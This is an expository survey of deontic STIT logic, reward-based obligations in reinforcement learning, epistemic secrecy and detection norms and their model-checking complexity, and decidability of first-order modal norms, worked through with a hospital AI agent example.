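See-to-it-that logic, or STIT, distinguishes what an agent brings about from what merely happens. Its models are trees, in which a moment is a point and a history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. The agent can choose one group and rule out the others, but it cannot pick a single history within the group it chooses.

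The formula [a cstit: φ], named after the logician Brian Chellas, is true if φ holds on every history in the choice that a makes. The deliberative version, [a dstit: φ], also requires that φ was not inevitable.

Suppose the hospital agent has to get record 17 to Dr Hale. It can email the record at once to an address it has not verified, or verify the address first.

| Choice | Outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|
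| Send at once | Dr Hale receives it immediately | 10 |
| Send at once | A stranger receives it | 0 |
| Verify first | Dr Hale receives it an hour later | 5 |

On the best history, the agent sends the record at once, without verifying the address, and the address is right. If "it ought to be that φ" means that φ holds on the best histories, then it ought to be that the agent sends the record without verifying the address. But the agent can't choose that history, because if it sends the record without verifying the address, the address may be wrong. The philosopher John Horty made this point with a gambling example, and in 2001 he developed an account of what an agent ought to do that compares choices instead of histories.

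On Horty's account, one choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, none of its outcomes is worse than any outcome of the other choice. A choice is optimal if no available choice is strictly better. An agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal choice guarantees φ. With l for "record 17 reaches someone outside the care team", the hospital's first rule becomes

⊙[a cstit: ¬l]

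where ⊙ is Horty's "ought". The formula captures the rule well, but it is false in this model. Sending at once does better if the address is right and worse if it is wrong, so both choices are optimal, and one of them may cause a leak. Valuing a leak at minus a million would not change this, because sending at once would still do better when the address is right. A hospital that calculates duties this way would find that its agent has no duty to prevent the leak.

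### Rules for self-driving cars

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), six driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. The paper formalises four and leaves out the other two as too vague.

One rule forbids hitting another car from behind. If c means that the car does so, the obvious formula is ⊙[a cstit: ¬c], but no choice can satisfy this when a collision is unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore prefer

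⊙[a cstit: ¬[a dstit: c]]

which requires only that the car does not deliberately ensure a collision. This seems to permit too much. A car that follows far too closely does not guarantee a collision, since the car ahead might never brake, so it satisfies the formula. Similarly, an agent that emails a record to an unverified address does not guarantee a leak. The stricter formula is better for the hospital, which can treat unavoidable leaks as a separate case.

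Under another rule, right of way is given, not taken. In the first formalisation, each car ought to see to it that it either stays put or has right of way from everyone else. It follows that a car that slides on a wet road and cannot stop ought to make everyone else give way. The revised version makes the cars as a group responsible for giving one of them right of way, and forbids each car to proceed without it. But it still follows, by the same derivation, that a sliding car ought to see to it that it has right of way.

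Under RSS, a car changing lanes should also not wait for a perfect gap. The paper formalises this as a duty not to ensure that the car waits for right of way. Unless waiting is unavoidable, the car's choice must therefore leave open a future in which it proceeds without right of way. But the right-of-way rule requires the car to exclude every such future. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that both duties can hold if the forbidden future depends on a later bad choice. This fails under their definition of duty, which counts every future that an optimal choice leaves open, including those with later mistakes. It would work if the right-of-way duty covered only futures in which the car keeps choosing well.

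Their last criticism is that RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents it is involved in. They interpret this as permission not to refrain from facilitating accidents between other cars. In STIT, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate such accidents. The equivalence is a theorem, but their formula for "facilitate" means "guarantee", and a car whose repeated braking contributes to a crash behind it does not guarantee the crash. The criticism may well be right, but the proof adds little support for it.

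### Checking duties against values

The trees are infinite, so the checking algorithm in the same paper uses a finite automaton. Each transition has a weight, and a further function combines the weights along a run into a value. To decide whether the agent ought to see to it that φ, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each action available at the start, build a version of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
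2. Compute the lowest and highest values of its runs.
3. Discard any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest value.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to test whether φ holds on every run.

The agent has the duty if every remaining action passes the check. Model-checking time grows as it does for LTL, but the time needed to find the lowest and highest values depends on how the weights combine. Summing positive weights over an infinite run gives every run infinite value, so no action is better than any other. Taking the minimum works better. For example, if each weight is a time to collision, the value of a run is the shortest time to collision in it.

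When other agents affect the outcome, the third step does not match Horty's account. Suppose braking is worth 10 or 1, depending on what another driver does, and swerving is worth 9 or 0 in the same two cases. Braking is better in both cases, but their ranges of values overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and can miss a duty to brake.

### Agents that learn from rewards

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) compares choices by their expected value instead, so an agent's obligations depend on how likely each result is. It uses Markov decision processes, the usual models in reinforcement learning, which specify the probability of each result of an action and the reward for each state. If the hospital agent's address for Dr Hale is right with probability 0.9, sending at once has an expected value of 9, compared with 5 for verifying,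 so the agent ought to send at once. If the hospital values a leak at −100 instead of 0, sending at once has an expected value of −1, and the agent ought to verify.

The paper also adds the assumption that would have reconciled the lane-changing rules, which is that the agent follows an optimal policy from now on. A policy specifies an action for every state, and a *strategic* duty is whatever the agent guarantees by following an optimal one. To check such a duty, the program computes an optimal policy, deletes every transition the policy does not use, and passes the rest to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

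This kind of checking is fast enough for fairly large models. One test used a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. Checking a strategic duty took 21 to 25 seconds for each of the seven formulas with published timings. Checking whether the agent had any strategy that would satisfy the formula took 47 to 63 seconds. Duties were probably quicker to check because fixing the policy left fewer than 200,000 transitions.

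The method can also find duties that arise after something goes wrong. In one example, a drone ought to reach a checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. The checker confirms that if the drone slips north instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. Nobody had to write a separate rule for this case. However, the wind pushes the drone off course, so the example shows recovery from bad luck rather than from a deliberate breach.

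The paper's main example shows the weakness of deriving duties from rewards. A drone carries hazardous material to a hospital and receives more reward for arriving sooner. Its designers also want it to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. Under the policy with the highest reward, it almost never avoids the playground. By the logic's definition, the drone therefore has no duty to avoid the playground, and even has a duty to make a visit there likely.

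Shea-Blymyer and Abbas respond by changing the policy rather than the rewards. Their best method increases the probability of avoiding the playground whenever it falls below 0.75, and otherwise increases the expected reward. The resulting policy keeps the probability near 0.75 and earns about 120, compared with 142 without the constraint. This is a sensible compromise, but the duty to avoid the playground now comes from the designers' formula, not the rewards.

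### What if the values are wrong?

Makarova and Abbas (2025) make this separation explicit in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One reward function describes the agent's mission, such as helping a person at home quickly. The norms would need a second reward function, under which the best policies are exactly those that comply, but nobody has written it. Writing it would require deciding which histories deserve the highest value, and stating that criterion would require a logical formula. Makarova and Abbas observe that this circularity seems to make the second reward function unnecessary, contrary to STIT's basic premise that obligations derive from utilities.

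Their algorithm therefore takes the formula as given and looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy it. They prove that it always ends with a compliant policy that no single change of action can improve without breaking the constraint. Such a policy can still be far from the best. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Adding random exploration sometimes helped it find the best policy.

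When duties come from values, a model checker can only check whether the values and the formula agree. If they disagree, the designers learn before deployment that at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree. In the hospital example, the duty changes from sending at once to verifying first when the value of a leak falls below −40, and the rulebook doesn't specify whether that value is −30 or −50.

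A positive result also provides little evidence about an agent that has not learned the optimal policy. To find out whether a trained agent complies, one can check its actual policy against the temporal formula, without an obligation operator.

Even correct values would produce strange duties, because everything the best choices guarantee becomes obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this in their 2020 paper. If staying in lane is best and also limits the motor's energy consumption, the car ought to limit its energy consumption, even if energy played no part in setting the values. An auditor reading a list of these duties could not tell a rule's purpose from its side effects.

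### Marking choices instead

Designers can avoid assigning values by marking which actions are allowed. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, assume that at each moment at least one of an agent's possible actions is allowed. O_a φ is true if φ holds on every history in which a takes an allowed action now. If the hospital marks "send at once" as not allowed, the agent has a duty to prevent the leak, regardless of the leak's probability or assigned value. The marks could be wrong too, but a lawyer can review a list of allowed actions more easily than a table of numbers.

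Four of their axioms describe how duties work:

- □φ → O_a φ: whatever is already settled is trivially obligatory.
- O_a φ → ¬O_a ¬φ: duties do not conflict.
- O_a φ → O_a [a]φ: a duty that φ is a duty to see to it that φ.
- O_a φ → □O_a φ: an agent's duties at a moment do not depend on what anyone does at that moment.

Here [a] is the Chellas operator, and □ means "on every history through this moment". Rong and Ding prove that these axioms, together with their others, form a complete proof system, and that the logic is decidable.

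One motivation for their logic is the legal theory of Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed law in terms of eight basic relations. Four are static and say who may or must do what. For example, a's claim that b apologise is the same thing as b's duty to a to apologise, and both become O_b [b]p. The other four concern the ability or inability to change such relations, and the central one is *power*. Someone who receives an offer for a phone has the power to accept it and so create a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the phone. Rong and Ding approximate a's power to bring about φ as

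◇[a]X φ

or, in words, it is possible for a to see to it that φ holds at the next moment. The hospital's ethics board has such a power over the agent. With d for "the agent deletes its transcripts", the board's power to require this is ◇[board]X O_agent [agent]d. The X is necessary because the agent's duties at the present moment are already fixed.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses. A power may take effect later than the next moment, and ◇ means physical possibility, which Hohfeld distinguished from legal power. For the legal sense, they offer another formula, in which a certain legal relation holds at the next moment whenever agent a does a certain thing. Both formulas still seem too broad. By leaking a record, the hospital agent can create a duty to notify the patient. Both formulas would count this as a legal power, but lawyers probably would not.

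### Checking one model or searching for any

Decidability concerns satisfiability, which settles whether a hospital's rules are consistent. As with first-order logic, checking a formula on one given model is often much easier. For STIT, the difficulty of satisfiability varies widely:

| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent, no time | NP-complete |
| Several agents, no time | NEXPTIME-complete |
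| Several agents with time, no group operator | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Rong and Ding's logic, with time, duties and one operator for all agents together | Decidable |
| Arbitrary groups, at least three agents | Undecidable |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Solving a 2-EXPTIME problem can take up to 2^(2^p) steps, where p is a polynomial in the size of the input.

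Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved the undecidability result for groups in 2008. A model checker can still evaluate a group duty in a given finite model. If the logic has no time operators, the checker can go through the model's worlds and find which ones each group's joint choice leaves open. But no program can always determine whether a set of rules about arbitrary groups is consistent. This limit matters for norms such as the cars' shared duty to give one of them right of way and the duties that hospitals assign to teams of agents.

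*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm for the duties of individual agents that always halts with either a proof or a countermodel. It covers Horty's account of duty without using utilities, because van Berkel and Lyon had already shown how to convert utility models into equivalent models that only mark which histories are ideal for each agent. Given a list of facts and duties, the algorithm can determine whether an agent has a further duty, whether a proposed choice complies, and whether the agent can still fulfil all its duties together. The proof or countermodel gives an auditor a reason for each answer. However, the logic describes a single moment, so it can't represent the hospital's one-day deadline for notifying a patient.

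## Why is it costly to check norms about what someone knows?

The hospital's fifth rule, that no outsider may ever come to know that a patient was tested, is a requirement on other people's knowledge. A program that checks it needs a model of what outsiders can see as well as a model of what the agent does. The usual language for such rules is epistemic temporal logic, which adds a knowledge operator K to the temporal operators. With o for an outsider, the rule becomes

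G ¬K_o ONCE test

or, in words, at every moment the outsider does not know that the test has taken place. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, use this formula to define opacity, the computer-science term for this kind of secrecy.

### Why one log cannot show a breach

The designer first specifies which facts the outsider can see at each step. K_o φ is then true at a given moment of a run if φ is true at the same moment of every possible run that has looked the same to the outsider so far. This definition assumes perfect recall, meaning that the outsider remembers the whole sequence of observations, including how many steps have passed.

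Whether a run breaks the rule therefore depends on what else the system could have done. Two hospitals could have identical logs, yet the outsider might know of the test in only one of them, because the messages about an untested patient would have looked different only at that hospital. A monitor that has only the log can't determine which hospital broke the rule.

The definition also assumes that the outsider knows how the system works, which is cautious for a secrecy rule because most real outsiders know less.

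Engineers who are unsure how a component behaves usually let the model do more than the real system can. This is safe for checking that records stay within the care team, because if the model never sends one outside, the real system won't either. It is unsafe for checking a secrecy rule, such as one that keeps an outsider from learning that a test took place. Each extra run is a possible innocent explanation for what the outsider saw, but the real system may not be able to produce that run, so the model can pass when the real system reveals the secret. A model that allows every sequence of events always passes, because some run without a test matches anything the outsider observes. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, warns in general terms that a model may include executions that are impossible in reality. The warning is especially relevant to an agent built on a language model, because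 engineers can often say only what such an agent might do.

### Tracking what an outsider could know

Suppose an employer asks the hospital's agent every day whether an employee has any appointments. The agent normally answers, but refuses once the employee has had a test. It also refuses when the appointment system is down, which never lasts more than a day. The model has four states and starts in Quiet:

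| State | Meaning | Employer sees | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | No test so far | Answer | Quiet, Test, Outage |
| Test | The test takes place today | Answer | Held |
| Held | The test has taken place | Refusal | Held |
| Outage | No test so far, system down | Refusal | Quiet |

To work out what the employer knows, a program called an observer keeps the set of all states that the system could be in. After each observation, it collects the possible next states of everything in the set and discards those that don't match what the employer has just seen. If the employee has a test on the second day, the observer does the following:

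| Day | Employer sees | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer | Quiet |
| 2 | Answer | Quiet, Test |
| 3 | Refusal | Held, Outage |
| 4 | Refusal | Held |

On day 3, an outage could explain the refusal. On day 4 that explanation is ruled out, so a test has taken place in every state the employer still considers possible. The employer therefore knows that a test took place, and the agent has broken the rule by refusing to disclose anything.

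If outages could last any number of days, Outage would stay in the set from day 4 on, and the formula would be true. The employee's test and the agent's messages would be the same as before.

Even then, the employer can learn something. An answer after a refusal leaves only Quiet in the set, so the employer knows that no test has taken place. The formula allows this. A stricter version forbids both kinds of knowledge:

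G ¬(K_o ONCE test ∨ K_o ¬ONCE test)

Bollig mentions health status as a case where people often want the stricter version. The hospital should probably want it too, because an employer who can tell that most of the staff weren't tested will start to wonder about the others.

Both formulas treat knowledge as certainty. If outages can last a week but almost never do, an employer who gets seven refusals in a row will be nearly sure there was a test, yet the original formula will still be true. Hospitals that care about strong suspicion would need a model with probabilities and a threshold.

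### How the number of sets grows

Four states form 16 possible sets, but the observer in the original example can reach only five of them. In other systems, the observer can reach many more. Suppose a test can start only on days when a mobile clinic is parked outside, and then goes through ten stages, one a day. A passer-by who can see whether the clinic is there can infer that the patient may be in the third stage exactly if the clinic was there two days ago. The passer-by therefore has to remember whether the clinic was there on each of the last ten days, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 sets, although the system has only 11 states (one for each stage and one for "no test under way").

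Checking what an observer of a system with n states knows may require tracking up to 2^n sets of states. Even n can be large, since a system described by 30 yes-or-no variables can have about a billion states.

A model checker can generate the sets one at a time as it searches for a breach, rather than store them all at once, and n bits are enough to record which states a set contains. Memory use therefore stays polynomial in n, though the search may take exponential time. Bollig shows that checking the secrecy formula is PSPACE-complete.

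The proof that checking whether a secret is safe is PSPACE-hard uses a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every finite sequence of signals. Given such an automaton, one builds a system in which a hidden test may or may not take place. Any sequence of signals may follow a test, but if there is no test, only sequences that the automaton accepts may occur. The test stays secret exactly if every sequence that can follow it can also occur without it, which means that the automaton accepts every sequence.

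### Secrecy is harder than detection

Some norms require knowledge instead of forbidding it. A hospital might require its privacy officer, p, to find out about any leak within D steps:

G(leak → F[0,D] K_p ONCE leak)

Here F[0,D] means "within D steps". Engineers call a system that satisfies such a formula "diagnosable", because they first studied the problem for hidden faults in machines.

This formula looks more complicated than the secrecy formula but is easier to check. It fails exactly when two runs, only one of which contains a leak, look the same to the officer until D steps after the leak. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system side by side, which involves at most n² combinations of states. Bollig gives the complexity as polynomial in the size of the system and D. A breach of secrecy, however, is a run for which *every* run that looks the same contains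 the test. Comparing two copies can't establish that, so the checker needs the sets.

The detection formula needs a deadline because a system can satisfy a duty to detect leaks "eventually" even if the privacy officer takes years to find out. In one of Bollig's examples, a hidden error always leads to a visible change of signal, but the normal signal can first continue for any finite time. The observer of such a system always finds out eventually, but no value of D is large enough to guarantee detection by the deadline.

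The hospital may also have several privacy officers who see different parts of its records. To require that at least one of them finds out, Bollig and colleagues join the officers' knowledge formulas with "or". Checking each outsider separately is not enough to ensure secrecy if outsiders share information. One might see the mobile clinic and another receive the refusals, and only together could they infer the test. The hospital should model outsiders who might talk to each other as a single observer who sees everything that any of them sees.

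### What makes checking more expensive

The computation needed to check rules about knowledge rises sharply as the rules become more complicated. Every row of the table assumes perfect recall, and only the last row allows events to happen at any real-numbered time.

| What the checker has to handle | Cost |
|---|---|
| Detection within D steps | Polynomial time |
| The secrecy formula | PSPACE-complete |
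| Any formula with only future operators and no nesting of different agents' knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, with past operators as well | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Future operators, with unlimited nesting of different agents' knowledge | Nonelementary |
| Common knowledge | Undecidable |
| The secrecy formula in dense time | Undecidable |

#### Past operators

Formulas about the future are easier to check because two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so the observer can forget how the system got there. But the two histories may have different pasts. If the hospital's agent started answering again once the test results were out, the observer could no longer tell from the state Quiet alone whether there had been a test, and would have to store pairs such as "Quiet, tested" and "Quiet, not tested".

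For the secrecy formula, this only doubles the number of items, so checking it remains in PSPACE despite its past operator. A longer formula can require the observer to track many facts about the past, and the number of combinations of these facts grows exponentially with the formula's length. Writing down even one set may then take exponential memory.

Bollig and colleagues prove that this cost is unavoidable, even for formulas with a single knowledge operator. Their proof concerns tilings, in which square tiles with coloured edges must fill a grid so that neighbouring edges match. Deciding whether a grid of width 2^m and some finite height can be filled is EXPSPACE-complete. In their construction:

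1. The system outputs a grid tile by tile, one row after another, and numbers the columns.
2. It may also attach one hidden mark to a tile and a second hidden mark to another.
3. The observer sees the tiles but not the marks, so every placement of the marks looks the same.
4. "The observer knows that if the marks are on vertical neighbours, their edges match" is therefore true only if *all* vertical neighbours match.

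One knowledge operator thus checks every vertical pair of tiles at once, although the tiles in each pair are 2^m positions apart. The past operators identify these pairs by comparing column numbers.

This result has little bearing on the hospital's fifth rule, whose formula is short and fixed. It is more relevant when the secret is a pattern of events, such as "tested within a month of the first visit and not treated since".

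Deadlines can increase the memory needed for checking. The EXPSPACE result covers them on a restricted reading, where "an alarm within three to five steps" means that the *first* alarm occurs in that period. On the usual reading, any alarm in the period counts, even if there was an earlier one. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that checking deadlines on the usual reading would require doubly exponential memory.

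#### Knowledge about knowledge

A hospital might want its privacy officer to know that an outsider does not know about the test. To check this, the officer's observer has to track both the state of the system and what the outsider might have seen. With four states, there are up to 4 × 16 = 64 combinations of a state and a set of states that the outsider considers possible. The officer's observer may have to distinguish up to 2^64 sets of these combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

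Each further switch from one agent's knowledge to another's adds another exponential to the memory needed for checking. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2024) establishes the exact complexity for formulas without past operators, which had been an open problem for 20 years. One level of knowledge is PSPACE-complete, two alternating levels are EXPSPACE-complete, and three require doubly exponential memory. If the number of levels is unlimited, the problem is nonelementary. Repeating the same agent's operator adds no level, because an agent knows the same things in all histories that it can't tell apart.

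Norms rarely mention more than two levels, so the nonelementary result is less serious for most of them than it sounds. In practice, it means that a hospital should avoid the second level if it can. Here it can, because the privacy officer can already conclude from a successful check of the secrecy formula that outsiders cannot find out, provided the model is right.

Restricting the temporal operators can also make checking faster. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study a logic of knowledge and past time. They show that checking takes time at most polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications and at most exponential for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested. Roughly speaking, positive specifications require knowledge and negative ones require ignorance, the same contrast as between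 detection and secrecy.

Replacing K with explicit quantifiers over executions does not avoid the problem. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* extends a logic with such quantifiers to cover what knowledge operators can express and finds model checking is still nonelementary.

Common knowledge is even harder to check. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If agents have perfect recall, no algorithm can check formulas about common knowledge in general. A rule that two hospitals' agents may transfer a patient only once their agreement is common knowledge would need an operator for common knowledge.

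#### Dense time

The examples so far have counted time in steps. In dense time, an event can happen at any real-numbered moment, and the outsider sees the exact time of every visible event. Bollig proves that no algorithm can then check even the simple secrecy formula in general. The proof uses the same two kinds of run as before, but with an automaton that has clocks, and no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts every timed sequence of signals.

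The observer fails in dense time because each run that matches the observations can have its own clock readings. The number of readings the observer must store may have no limit, so a finite collection of sets is not enough. Bollig's timed logic remains decidable without knowledge operators. Checking the duty to detect a leak within a fixed time also remains decidable, because comparing two runs is still enough.

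Rounding times to whole seconds or minutes can fix this by bringing the secrecy formula back into PSPACE. This is reasonable if outsiders see only rounded timestamps. But if the agent takes half a second longer to answer questions about tested patients, the leak won't appear in a model that uses minutes. It could appear in one that uses milliseconds, but that model would usually have many more states.

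### Observers with less memory

Checking takes much less computation if the observer remembers nothing and knows only what it can see now. According to Bozzelli and colleagues, adding knowledge operators, even for common knowledge, then leaves the complexity of model checking unchanged. It remains PSPACE-complete for LTL and polynomial-time for the branching-time logic CTL. The hospital's secrecy rule can be written in CTL if the states record whether a test has taken place.

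But the result would be misleading. In the four-state example, an employer without memory sees a refusal on day 4 and considers both Held and Outage possible, just as on day 3. The checker would therefore report that the original system keeps the secret, even though anyone who remembers the previous day's refusal can work it out. An employer who knew the date but had forgotten all earlier messages would not discover the test either.

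Underestimating what someone remembers is dangerous when checking a secrecy norm but safe when checking a duty to detect something. If a privacy officer could recognise a leak from today's dashboard alone, an officer who also remembers last week could too. A hospital can therefore check a duty to detect leaks without modelling the officer's memory. If the check fails, the hospital can repeat it with a more realistic model.

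The assumption that an agent is memoryless is also accurate for some programs. Suppose the hospital requires its policy engine to approve an email only if the engine knows that the recipient belongs to the care team. If the engine decides each request using only that request and the current staff list, it has no memory to model. Few outsiders are memoryless, though, because most of them keep their emails.

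Between these extremes, designers can give an observer a limited memory by making the memory part of the system's state. If the memory consists of the last w observations, the computation needed to check a norm grows exponentially with w. If a small automaton describes what the observer remembers, and the number of agents is fixed, the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and the system. This could suit a language-model agent that keeps a short structured summary between sessions. It suits an outsider only if the hospital has good reason to believe the outsider will forget the rest.

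### Model checkers and proofs

The available tools reflect these computational demands. MCMAS, the model checker that also handles obligations, treats agents as memoryless. Bozzelli and colleagues report that another tool, MCK, also supports observers that remember only the time and observers with perfect recall. Newer work often still uses the memoryless approach, which takes less computation. For example, *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) computes what each agent knows from the current state of the whole system, so agents can use the past only if the state records it.

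Theorem proving avoids enumerating sets. *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Nemati and Dam, 2025) gives proof rules for agents that remember everything they have observed but can't tell how many steps others have taken in between. This assumption is often more realistic than a shared step count, since outsiders rarely know how many operations a hospital's agent performs between two emails. Part of the underlying logic has been formalised in Isabelle.

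Nemati and Dam apply the rules to Peterson's algorithm, which stops two threads of a program from using a shared resource at the same time. Each thread waits in a loop until it has ruled out a conflict. They outline a proof that whenever a thread enters the protected part of the program, it knows that the condition for waiting was false just before its last step. With further conditions on what the other thread can change, this implies that the two threads are never in the protected part together. A similar argument could show that the hospital's agent sends a record only when it knows who the recipient is. The rules are sound but not complete, so failing to find a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

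Proving secrecy means proving ignorance, so every run with a test needs a matching run without one. Sometimes a short argument is enough to show this. In the version of the example where outages can last any number of days, replacing Test with Quiet and Held with Outage turns any run with a test into another possible run that has no test and looks the same to the employer. This argument doesn't need an observer, and it would still work if each of the four states stood for a million states.

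## Which intensional norms escape model checking altogether?

The secrecy formula concerns one patient and one test. A real rulebook quantifies over patients, records and recipients, and combining these quantifiers with operators such as O and K can make reasoning about the rules undecidable. Even without quantifiers, some logics define no models for a checker to search, and some norms concern intentions that nobody can determine by examining the agent.

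### One-place predicates are enough

First-order logic is undecidable, but some of its fragments are decidable. One of them allows only one-place predicates, such as Impostor(r), and no two-place ones, such as Team(r, x). In 1962 Saul Kripke showed that adding a modal operator to this fragment makes it undecidable.

The proof uses the fact that a single two-place predicate is enough to make first-order logic undecidable. Agadzhanian, Rybakov and Shkatov (2023), in *Algorithmic complexity of monadic multimodal predicate logics with equality*, describe the "Kripke trick", which replaces every formula R(x, y) with

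◇(Q₁(x) ∧ Q₂(y))

Suppose ◇ means "it is permitted that", Q₁(x) means that the agent sends record x, and Q₂(y) means that y is the recipient. Then ◇(Q₁(x) ∧ Q₂(y)) is true of exactly those pairs (x, y) for which, in some acceptable world, the agent sends x and y is the recipient. Each pair can have its own acceptable world, so the permitted pairs can form any two-place relation. An algorithm that decided whether such modal formulas are valid would therefore also decide whether any first-order formula about a two-place relation is valid, and no such algorithm exists.

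Rybakov and Shkatov (2017), in *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables*, prove undecidability even for formulas with only two variables and a single one-place predicate. Their result covers the first-order version of standard deontic logic. Without the deontic operator, first-order logic with two variables is decidable.

As with STIT, these results limit programs that check a rulebook for contradictions, not programs that evaluate a formula in a given finite model.

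### One free variable at a time

In the early 2000s, logicians found a restriction that often restores decidability. A formula is *monodic* if every part of it that stands inside a modal operator has at most one free variable, meaning a variable whose quantifier is outside the operator. Joshi and Padmanabha (2025), in *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model*, give the example that all adult citizens are obliged to pay taxes, where only x is free inside the operator. The hospital's rule about impostors is also monodic. With Receives(r) for "the agent sends r a record", it becomes

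∀r (B Impostor(r) → O ¬Receives(r))

The ban on sending records outside the care team is not monodic, because both x and r are free inside O:

∀x ∀r (¬Team(r, x) → O ¬Send(x, r))

Moving a quantifier inside the operator gives a monodic formula:

∀x O ∀r (¬Team(r, x) → ¬Send(x, r))

However, this changes the rule. The formula now refers to the care team in each ideal world instead of the team in the actual world, so it allows an ideal world in which the insurer has joined the team and receives the record. An axiom could require every team to have the same members in all ideal worlds, but that axiom would have two free variables inside O.

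The restriction works because a formula with one free variable behaves like a one-place predicate. A program can sort people and records into finitely many types by which of these formulas they satisfy. It then needs to track only which types occur in each world and how things change type between worlds, not which pairs are related. The non-modal part of the formula must also belong to a decidable fragment of first-order logic.

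The rule about impostors combines two operators. Kontchakov, Shkatov and Wolter (2026), in *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics*, prove that for formulas with one variable and no equality sign, combining two decidable logics gives another decidable logic, under a mild condition on their possible-worlds semantics. The result applies only if no axiom links the operators, so it would not cover a theory with the axiom that the agent believes it has every duty it in fact has.

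Expressions such as "the owner of the knife", which pick out different people in different worlds, are harder to handle. *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the earlier results for monodic formulas exclude both such expressions and counting, even though these are often the main reason for using first-order modal logic. The paper shows that several basic logics remain decidable when such expressions are allowed. For formulas with one variable, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete if every world contains the same individuals.

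Adding linear time makes even the one-variable fragment undecidable. This affects a hospital whose norms refer to "whoever is the privacy officer at the time". If runs are finite and individuals can appear but never disappear, the problem becomes decidable again, but the worst-case time grows at least as fast as Ackermann's function, which eventually exceeds an exponential tower of n twos.

A newer approach, the *bundled* fragments, requires each quantifier to be directly next to an operator but does not limit the number of variables. For example, ∃c K Opens(c) expresses Moore's case of knowing a safe's combination. Joshi and Padmanabha settle the last open case for models in which new individuals can appear. They prove that the fragment with the combinations ∃x□ and □∃x is decidable, although some of its formulas are true only in models with infinitely many individuals. The hospital's ban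 isn't bundled either, because the condition about the care team stands between the quantifiers and O.

### A fixed list of people and records

These restrictions are unnecessary if the hospital fixes a finite list of people and records. With two records and three recipients, the ban becomes six formulas without variables, one for each pair. An ordinary model checker can process them, and a program can decide whether they are consistent, because most propositional modal logics are decidable. Kripke's trick no longer causes undecidability, because a finite list has only finitely many two-place relations and a program can try them all. The drawback is that 1,000 records and 500 recipients turn one rule into 500,000 formulas.

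The hospital must set the limit on the number of individuals in advance. Agadzhanian and colleagues show why in a parallel case, with finitely many worlds instead of finitely many individuals. For any fixed finite set of worlds, formulas with one-place predicates and equality are decidable, even if there are infinitely many individuals. Whether a formula holds for *every* finite set of worlds is again undecidable for most standard logics.

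*Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2013) studies agents that work on a changing store of data, such as the records of a hospital that can't list all its future patients in advance. Checking such systems against first-order formulas about time and knowledge is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the system never holds more than a fixed number of data items at once and treats all unfamiliar items roughly alike, because a finite model that reuses a small set of names then satisfies the same formulas. An agent that never has more than 20 records open might meet these conditions, even if it handles a million over its lifetime.

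### Logics without models

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deontic cognitive event calculus presents a different obstacle, because it uses inference rules instead of possible worlds to define its operators. This approach is called *proof-theoretic semantics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces it to a remark by the logician Gerhard Gentzen that the rules for introducing a logical word define it. For example, the rule for introducing "and" allows one to infer "A and B" from A and B. The rule for inferring A from "A and B" follows from that definition.

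The calculus has no worlds for a model checker to examine, so a program can only test whether a formula containing its operators follows from the premises.

This obstacle comes from the logic, not the norm. If the hospital wrote the rule about impostors with a belief operator that refers to possible worlds, a model checker could evaluate it. In return, the calculus offers flexibility, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can add any operator for which they can supply suitable rules.

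### How ShadowProver works

ShadowProver is the theorem prover for this calculus. Its designers wanted to use existing first-order provers. One obvious way is to treat K and B as first-order predicates, which is fast but produces the contradiction about the owner of the knife. The other is to describe the calculus's whole proof system in first-order logic, which is accurate but can be "excruciatingly slow".

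*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a third way, called shadowing. ShadowProver replaces each modal formula with a single symbol, then runs a first-order prover. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) might become p, and K(a, Killer(Moe)) might become q. Neither symbol contains a name, so the prover cannot use the fact that Moe owns the knife to derive q from p.

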